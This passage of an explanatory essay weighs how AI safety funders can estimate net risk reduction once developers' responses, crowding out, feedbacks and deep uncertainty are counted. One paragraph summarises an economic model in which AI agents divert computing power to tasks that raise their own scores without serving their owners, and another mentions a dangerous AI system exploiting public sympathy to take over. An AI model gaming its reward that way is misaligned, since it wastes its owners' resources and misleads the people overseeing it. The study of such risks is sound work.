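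The source of each number matters too, because an estimate of one response may already include another. In Gan's model, labs offset a safety gain by racing faster, so a value of o taken from it already includes that speed-up. Only other acceleration, such as the half hour above, belongs in a. Peltzman's offset share for car-safety rules already includes crowding out, so an estimator who uses it should set c to zero.

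Crowding out and the loss of warning signs can also overlap. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* treats them as separate mechanisms but notes that companies' commercial reasons for safety work are closely tied to avoiding visible failures. If the tool prevents an embarrassing incident and a developer then cuts its safety team, the estimate could count the cut twice, as replaced effort and as a lost reaction to the incident. Giving each row of the list of responses a single term, as in the last column, prevents this.

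Funders can also count the same achievement more than once. Suppose the tool works only because a foundation pays for it, a non-profit builds it and a regulator lets companies use it. Each can truthfully say that the 0.42 basis points would not have happened without them, but if all three claim the full amount, the claims add up to 1.26. NunoSempere suggests approximating Shapley values, which divide the credit by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Here all three are indispensable, so each gets a third, or 0.14. The foundation needs this figure when it adds up achievements across the field. But if the other two are certain to do their part anyway, the foundation's decision changes the risk by the full 0.42, and that is the number to use when deciding on the grant.

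### One round of response or the settled outcome?

An offset share can describe people's immediate reaction or the situation after everyone has finished adjusting. Suppose developers take back a fraction f of whatever fall in risk they actually see. A one-basis-point gain first shrinks to 1 − f. But now developers see a smaller fall, so they have less reason to take extra risks. The process settles at a fall R that is consistent with their response to it:

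R = g − f × R, so R = g/(1 + f)

| Fraction taken back (f) | Effect after one round | Settled effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | −0.80 | 0.36 |

When f is 1 or more, the process settles only if developers adjust gradually, as with the forecaster's repeated corrections.

Under this rule, the settled effect is never negative, because developers who respond only to a fall in risk have no reason to keep taking extra risks once the fall is gone. By contrast, the backfire in *Notes on risk compensation* occurs because Trammell's developer responds to the safety work itself, and so keeps the extra capability even though the total risk has risen. The estimator therefore has to know whether people are responding to the work or to its result.

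Most of the offset shares in the literature are already settled, so they can go into the main formula as o. Gan's labs and Trammell's developer have finished adjusting, and road-safety researchers count deaths over several years. Someone who instead asks developers how they would react to each fall in risk gets f, and has to convert it with o = f/(1 + f). For example, an f of 0.3 gives an o of 0.23.

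Responses can also build on a success. If every basis point of safety persuades regulators to adopt measures that remove another h basis points, and those measures have the same effect in turn, the total is

g + gh + gh² + … = g/(1 − h)

Errors in h matter much more when h is high. When h is 0.2, the programme achieves 1.25 times its fixed-behaviour effect, and an error of 0.1 in h changes this only to 1.11 or 1.43. When h is 0.8, the multiple is 5, and the same error changes it to 3.3 or 10. Using the average h instead of the full range can also understate the effect. If h is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, the average multiple is 5.1, but putting the average h of 0.7 into the formula gives 3.3. At h = 1 the formula no longer works, and the effect grows until something outside the formula stops it.

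Climate scientists have the same difficulty with feedbacks that amplify warming. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this kind of formula to explain why estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide have a long upper tail. Hannart et al. (2009) replied that, within the same framework, reducing uncertainty about feedbacks reduces uncertainty about warming almost in proportion. Research on h would therefore be useful, even though a large h makes the result very sensitive to small errors.

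*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that give computing power to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to tasks that earn them a high score but do nothing for their owners. More diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, which lowers the expected profit from useful work, so the agents divert still more. The settled response is x₀/(1 − Γ), where x₀ is the response with the risk held fixed and Γ is the fraction of each increase in diversion that comes back as further diversion. The response therefore grows very large as Γ approaches the breaking point at 1.

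In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. If the agents care slightly more about their scores, the low outcome can disappear, leaving only the high one. Γ reaches 1 at that point, and a multiplier calculated beforehand can't be used to estimate the jump. Pinter also used leading language models to generate plausible inputs, and the central values gave a single outcome with little amplification for now. This is weak evidence because those inputs are guesses too.

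In the same model, when every company spends more on verifying its agents' work, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly cancels the reduction in diversion. It would be easy to miss this offset when listing actors, because nobody in the model decides to take more risk in response to better verification.

### Replacing single values with a range

A single offset share of 0.3 hides the possibility of harm. Suppose the estimator instead considers four values. Zero is the best estimate from the seat-belt studies, 0.3 comes from Gan's model, 0.8 stands for a strong but incomplete response, and 1.8 is the result of Trammell's worked example. The probabilities below are judgments:

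| Offset share | Probability | Before acceleration | After half an hour, 75% scenario | After half an hour, 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1.8 | 10% | −0.48 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Average | | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The average offset share is 0.49, so people's responses leave 51% of the gain that survived crowding out. The chance of harm is 10% before acceleration. Half an hour of acceleration raises it to 30% in the 75% scenario, because it pushes the third row just below zero, but leaves it at 10% in the 25% scenario. The chance of harm can depend on a few minutes of assumed acceleration, so an estimator should show how far below zero the bad outcomes are as well as how likely they are.

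A table is enough for four offset shares, but if every input is uncertain, the estimator can draw a random value for each, calculate the net effect, and repeat this thousands of times. The average of the results is the expected effect, and the fraction below zero is the chance of harm. The simulation should average basis points rather than prices, because prices make no sense when the effect is negative.

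The draws shouldn't treat the inputs as independent if the same circumstances drive several of them. A developer about to release a model is likely to have planned its own safeguards, which raises c, and to release sooner if someone else supplies them, which raises o. Suppose c is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and o is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5:

| How the inputs move | Average share of the gain left |
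|---|---|
| High c comes with high o | 46% |
| Independently | 42% |
| High c comes with low o | 38% |

The average is higher when crowding out and offsetting rise together, because the strongest offsetting then applies to gains that crowding out has already reduced. The results are also more spread out. The programme keeps either 72% or 20% of its value in the first row, compared with 40% or 36% in the last.

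Sometimes one policy changes two terms, and the estimate should include both effects. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to an AI provider's system. Audits and fines increase investment in safety, but they also reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. The extra investment is the opposite of crowding out, so c is negative. If slower adoption also leaves developers with less money for research, a is negative too. A simulation that drew a and c independently would include cases where the fines affected only one of them, and would understate how much the results vary.

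### Why past response rates may stop working

Even a well-measured offset share can fail when it is used to guide a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in an argument known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimated how people had responded to prices, taxes and income in the past, and used these rates to predict the effects of new policies. But people's responses depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old rates no longer hold.

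His best-known example is inflation. Suppose companies produce 0.5% more for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected, because they mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. Inflation has averaged 2%, and output has been 0.5% higher in years when inflation reached 3%. A government that relied on this record would expect permanent inflation of 5% to raise output by 1.5%. But once companies expect 5%, the gain disappears. The record was accurate and would have been useful for predicting next year's output under the old policy.

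Lucas also rejected the hope that people adjust slowly enough for the old rates to work for a while, because some rates change at once. If the government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, people know their income will recover, so they keep spending much as before, which is immediately a larger share of their after-tax income. Even where the adjustment is slow, the estimate should include the harm it eventually causes.

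For the monitoring tool, an offset share of 0.3 might describe how developers respond to an unexpected donation. If the foundation instead promises to pay for a new tool every year, developers can plan on this by hiring fewer safety researchers and starting more dangerous models that they expect the next tool to make safe. If c rose to 0.6 and o to 0.5, each tool would achieve 0.2 basis points before acceleration instead of 0.42, and five tools would achieve 1 instead of 2.1. A binding limit on development speed would lower the rates, since developers couldn't respond by racing faster.

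The critique applies less to a single small grant, which developers will probably treat like earlier ones. It applies most to standing programmes, laws and agreements between companies, because those are meant to change what people expect. Lucas thought people's responses to such a policy were predictable only if it followed a clear rule that they understood. A funder that publishes the conditions for its future grants is therefore easier to evaluate than one that decides case by case. But a clear promise of support is easier for developers to exploit, so the foundation might do better to promise money only to companies that maintain their own safety spending.

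### What should a report disclose?

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which sets out the British government's rules for uncertain estimates, asks officials for a central estimate and a range, with the assumptions behind both. They must at least test how the result changes with the main assumptions and give switching values, which show how far an input would have to move before the project stopped being worthwhile. The guide also warns that ordinary ranges often miss rare, extreme outcomes. In the example before acceleration, a range that excluded the worst tenth of cases would miss the only case in which the programme does harm.

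The appraisal guide of Britain's housing ministry, MHCLG, has a useful way to show how much of a result depends on newer methods. It puts benefits from "tried and trusted" methods in one row and those from "evolving" methods in another, then gives one benefit-cost ratio without the second row and one with it. An AI safety report could likewise give the fixed-behaviour figure beside the net one, although neither would count as tried and trusted. For the monitoring tool, the report would contain:

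| What to disclose | Entry for the monitoring tool |
|---|---|
| Fixed-behaviour effect and its source | 1 basis point for $120 million, from Impact List's estimate |
| Crowding out, and where the freed money goes | 0.4 (assumed); $48 million, mostly to capabilities |
| Offset shares and their probabilities | Four settled values, averaging 0.49 |
| Acceleration | Half an hour, including the freed money |
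| Average net effect | 0.16 basis points (75% scenario) or 0.22 (25% scenario) |
| Chance of harm | 30% or 10% |
| Acceleration that would cancel the average gain | 1.1 or 1.7 hours |
| Probability of the 1.8 offset share that would cancel it | 29% or 35%, with the other probabilities reduced in proportion |
| When the response rates apply | A one-off gift, with no legal limit on speed |

The report should also say how good the evidence for each number is. The Homes and Communities Agency ranked a purpose-built investigation best, followed by values from earlier evaluations, with allowance for differences between the projects. Standard values are adequate only if the analyst explains the choice. British officials could do better than standard values because *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* had collected results from more than 280 evaluations of local economic projects.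 AI safety has no such collection, so most entries in the table are adequate at best.

HM Treasury also requires officials to correct for optimism by looking at how far similar projects fell short of their forecasts. AI safety funders can't yet calculate that correction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. But funders could start a record by writing down, before they make a grant, the responses they expect. A year later, they could check whether developers had cancelled their own monitoring, released a withheld model or bought more computing power, and use the errors in their predictions to correct the next estimate.

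## How should a funder decide when even the direction of the effect is uncertain?

The monitoring tool reduced risk on average but had a 10–30% chance of raising it. How much that should worry a funder depends on what else they know. If the offset share is certain to be below 1, the programme helps and only the size of its effect is in doubt, so the funder just has to check whether something else is cheaper. If the programme might do harm, the funder may be able to put a defensible probability on that, or there may be no particular probability that anyone can defend.

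Suppose a foundation has $120 million for technical safety research, evaluations, or advocacy for a legal limit on the speed of AI development. These illustrative figures give the basis points of risk removed, after crowding out and without acceleration:

| Programme | If nobody responds | Main response | Average net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 1.0 | Developers take more risk | 0.51 |
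| Evaluations | 0.6 | Developers take more risk | 0.31 |
| Policy advocacy | 0.8 | Political backlash | 0.40 |

Research and evaluations have the same offset share, which averages 0.49, as it did for the monitoring tool. The advocates have a 1% chance of winning a limit that lowers the risk by 80 basis points and a 1% chance of provoking a backlash that raises it by 40 basis points.

If the foundation trusts these probabilities, it should fund research. The average reduction from research, 0.51, already includes the 10% chance that it backfires. A foundation that only wants to make catastrophe less likely has no reason to prefer a guaranteed reduction of 0.40 over that.

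But small changes can reverse the ranking. If the chance of a backlash is 0.7% instead of 1%, advocacy achieves 0.52 and comes first. If it is 2%, advocacy achieves nothing. Research also falls behind advocacy if the probability of the worst offset share, 1.8, is 18% instead of 10%. Nobody can estimate such probabilities this precisely. Choosing the wrong programme matters little when the two are nearly equal, such as when advocacy is better than research by only 0.01. It matters more when the plausible range is wide, because at a 3% chance of backlash, advocacy raises the risk by 0.4 basis points.

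### When no probability seems defensible

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes harmless ignorance about distant effects from a more serious kind, and calls the harmless cases simple. For example, if you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children could become a dictator. But walking past her could have the same result, for exactly matching reasons. Both possibilities therefore deserve equal probability, and they cancel out when you compare the expected value of the two actions.

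In complex cases, there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. One example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no justification for treating them as equally strong.

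AI safety research is a complex case in Greaves's sense. It may encourage a developer to build something more dangerous, as in Trammell's model, or make it easier for rivals to hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. Whether or not that is right, a funder of AI safety faces the harder kind of ignorance.

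Greaves considers describing such ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The foundation might say only that the chance of a backlash is between 0% and 3%, and that the average offset share is between 0 and 1.8. Under one possible rule, maximality, an option is acceptable unless another has a higher expected value for every probability in the set. All three programmes are acceptable under this rule, and so is keeping the money. Mogensen (2020) argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that many priorities proposed by effective altruists are in tension with this rule.

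Greaves is tentative about how serious the problem is. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks the problem is fundamental because an estimate can include only the outcomes that somebody has imagined, and describes even those vaguely. In 2010, someone estimating the effect of AI warnings would probably not have included the possibility that readers would start leading AI companies.

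He argues that we can't assume the effects we haven't noticed cancel out, because each effect we discover is evidence about the others. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of AI systems, then realise that public sympathy could help a dangerous system take over. That should probably change your view of the effects you still haven't noticed, but it is unclear by how much. People also tend to discover the effects that interest them, so the known effects aren't a fair sample.

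His worked case is research on control measures for AI, such as monitoring. He assigns values to futures run by rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or anything else, and multiplies them by the changes in probability that the research causes. The result can change sign within the ranges he finds plausible:

| What changes | Net effect before | Net effect after |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a future run by benevolent humans falls from 2.0 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
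| The research raises the chance of rogue AI by half a point instead of lowering it by as much | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Most of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to other bad outcomes instead of benevolent humans | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says the inputs are "pulled out of thin air", and he argues that nobody can justify narrower ranges. The table therefore shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is likely. The first row matters less to a funder who mainly wants to protect people alive today, because it depends on how human rule compares with AI rule across the whole future. The other two rows are harder for that funder to discount, because companies could become complacent or the research could change the race in a way that leads to a war with new weapons.

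### Best guesses and bracketing

In 2026 DiGiovanni answered the main objections to his argument. One is that people make ordinary decisions without knowing every possible consequence. He replies that ordinary decisions rarely depend on how we fill in the missing details, whereas decisions about the whole future do. Another is that intuition is worth following if it is even slightly better than chance. He replies that intuition may also reflect our biases, and that it is unclear how to weigh these against whatever truth it tracks. A third is that a funder has to choose something anyway. He replies that having to choose doesn't give the funder a reason to prefer either option.

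The effects of keeping the money are just as hard to foresee, so these answers don't favour keeping it. DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide decisions. A foundation already committed to AI safety can therefore act on its best guess, as long as it doesn't present it as a well-supported estimate of all the consequences.

The dispute is far from settled. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of the argument attracted 76 essays but did not significantly change the judges' minds. This outcome is only weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

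Another approach is to set aside the effects that nobody can assess, which *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) calls bracketing. The paper compares a bednet donation, worth 10 to a child, with paying for a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future people gain 50 if resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% with the wish and somewhere between 30% and 80% with the bednets. Counting everyone, the expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the bednets, so neither is clearly better. If the donor sets aside the effects on future people, the bednets are better, because they are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

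For the foundation, bracketing would favour research or evaluations that prevent ordinary harms, such as AI systems hacking companies. But it may also remove the main reason for funding AI safety. A commenter on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* expects that, without far-future effects, AI risk work would struggle to compete with the best animal welfare projects. Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, though Kollin and colleagues propose a version for sequences of choices that keeps this from leaving the donor worse off.

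### Choosing without a single best guess

Short of bracketing, the foundation can see which comparisons hold up across the whole range of responses. The economist Charles Manski recommends reporting bounds, the range of results consistent with assumptions the analyst can defend, instead of adding doubtful assumptions to reach a single number. Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed, tests each option in many scenarios and looks for one that does acceptably well across them. The extreme cases serve both methods:

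| Offset share | Chance of backlash | Research | Evaluations | Advocacy | Half research, half advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 3% | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.8 | 0% | −0.8 | −0.48 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 3% | −0.8 | −0.48 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Every programme's bounds include zero, so the bounds alone don't rule out any programme. But suppose the foundation can defend the assumption that developers respond to the risk they see, not to the safety work itself. Then their response, once it settles, can't turn a gain into a loss. The bounds become 0 to 1.0 for research and 0 to 0.6 for evaluations, and research is at least as good as evaluations in every case. The comparison with advocacy remains unresolved.

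One robust approach is to minimise the largest regret, which is the most a choice could fall short of the best one. Research could fall short by up to 1.6 basis points (in the third row), advocacy by 1.4, evaluations by 1.28 and keeping the money by 1.0. An even split between research and advocacy could fall short by at most 0.8. Under this rule the foundation would therefore split its money, although research alone has the best average result.

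This answer depends heavily on the worst case. If the highest plausible offset share is 1.1, the figure from airport metal detectors, research's largest regret drops to 0.9 and research becomes a better choice than keeping the money. Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize in the competition, suggests comparing the midpoints of the ranges and allowing for their widths. With a maximum share of 1.8, the midpoints are 0.1 for research and 0.2 for advocacy, but with a maximum of 1.1, research's midpoint rises to 0.45, above advocacy's. One judge objected that the edges of such ranges are too vague for this method to guide decisions.

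Break-even values avoid the need to choose a worst case. Research beats advocacy when

average offset share < 0.2 + 0.4 × chance of backlash in per cent

At a 1% chance of backlash, research beats advocacy if the offset share is below 0.6. Gan's 26–34% and most of the road-safety results are below that, so research looks better. With no chance of backlash, the share must be below 0.2, and the same evidence favours advocacy. The foundation can therefore concentrate on how likely a backlash is instead of debating every input.

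The foundation can compare some options without estimating the response. Research and evaluations lose the same share of their effect, so research achieves five-thirds as much if that share is below 1. If the share is above 1, research does more harm than evaluations, but keeping the money is better than funding either. Evaluations are therefore never the single best choice. Under the rule that won Elliott Thornley first prize in the competition, the foundation would drop them and choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one plausible set of probabilities. Aldred and Tremlett quote a judge who considers this very weak support for an option, since the same option could be terrible under another set. For example, one set might favour staying at a fairly responsible AI company, and another might favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

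Developers may game evaluations in ways that don't affect research. A funder comparing the two can ignore only the part of developers' response that is the same for both.

### Combining programmes and buying information

Splitting the money between research and advocacy limits regret because they fail for different reasons. A portfolio can do better if one programme weakens the harmful response to another. Suppose the foundation spends $60 million on research and $60 million on evaluations designed to expose the flaws in new safety methods. Developers who know about the flaws are less likely to take extra risks. Before developers respond, the two programmes remove 0.8 basis points of risk. If the evaluations cut the average offset share from 0.49 to 0.2, the net reduction is 0.64 basis points, compared with 0.51 for research alone. The combination beats research alone if the evaluations bring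 the share below about 0.36.

Advocacy could also protect the gains from research, because a speed limit would stop developers from responding by going faster. But advocacy has only a 1% chance of winning the limit, so this protection adds almost nothing to the average.

The foundation could also pay for a study of the response before choosing. If the study revealed which of the four offset shares was correct, the foundation would fund research when the share was 0 or 0.3 and advocacy when it was 0.8 or 1.8. The average effect would rise from 0.51 to 0.67 basis points. If the programmes can be scaled down without losing efficiency, the study is worth up to 24% of the budget, or about $29 million. Three-quarters of the improvement comes from finding out whether the share is 1.8.

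No study could be that accurate. But evaluators with access inside a company could record whether the company brings releases forward after a safety improvement, which makes evaluations more valuable than they look in the first table. The foundation could also pay out its research money in stages and watch what developers do. The results would have to arrive before the most dangerous period, and developers might respond differently to a small grant than to a permanent programme.

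Without defensible probabilities, nobody can calculate what a study is worth. DiGiovanni adds that more thought might lead to a programme that is clearly better than doing nothing but not clearly better than what the funder would have chosen without it. In that case, the funder would have had no reason to pay for the extra thought.

### Does advocacy escape the problem?

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that safety work similar to what AI companies already do rarely changes the overall balance, whereas policy advocacy does. This argument has some force because companies have little reason to lobby for strict limits on themselves, so donor-funded advocacy displaces little of their own. A binding limit would also preserve safety gains.

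That second advantage begins only after the advocates win. Before then, the companies that stand to lose can fight back. In the example, if their lobbying halves the chance of a limit, the benefit falls to 0.4 basis points and the risk of a backlash cancels it out. Lobbying that only defeats a bill at worst restores the original position, but a permanent industry alliance can make things worse than before because it may go on to block measures that would otherwise have passed.

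So far, advocates have mostly won less than they wanted. For example, SB 53 followed the veto of an earlier bill, and the RAISE Act was weakened. This suggests that opposition usually reduces the gain without reversing it. But these are only a few laws, and none limits the speed of development.

People can also use warnings in ways their authors didn't intend. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that some approaches to studying existential risk could increase harm, partly because governments might use the danger to justify exceptional measures. Kollin and colleagues cite the worry that publicity about catastrophes shows malicious people how to cause them.

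So advocacy has the same problem, but the responses to it are easier to observe. Bills, votes and much lobbying are public, while a developer can change its release plans in secret. Advocates can also choose demands that provoke less resistance. A reporting law that has an 8% chance of passing and would lower the risk by 10 basis points if passed has the same expected direct effect as the speed limit, 0.8 basis points, and gives companies less reason to organise against it.

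### What funders do in practice

Funders seem to use much simpler methods. In a review published in July 2026 but written some years earlier, NunoSempere says that grant evaluators usually rely on expert intuition and an implicit standard for what to fund. He reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants, typically spends about an hour on each. When he published the review, he added that he no longer thought such estimates were worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

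NunoSempere also describes a model by the research group Rethink Priorities that allows for a negative outcome. With its default settings, spending $8–20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be about $133–333 million per basis point. Rethink Priorities offers the model as an illustration, not as a standard for grants.

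His own proposal is that funders should eagerly support work that costs less than about $5.4 million per basis point and be very suspicious of anything above about $3 billion. At the lower price, the existential-risk community could remove all the risk with the money it has. The higher is roughly the price per basis point of a project that employed tens of millions of people for decades to eliminate the risk. The foundation's three programmes average $235 million per basis point for research, $300 million for advocacy and $392 million for evaluations. All three fall between the thresholds, so his proposal doesn't settle whether to fund them.

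The thresholds also assume that a programme helps. For work that might do harm, NunoSempere suggests that funders either choose projects they consider robustly good, such as research on how models work internally, or accept that some grants will have a negative effect.
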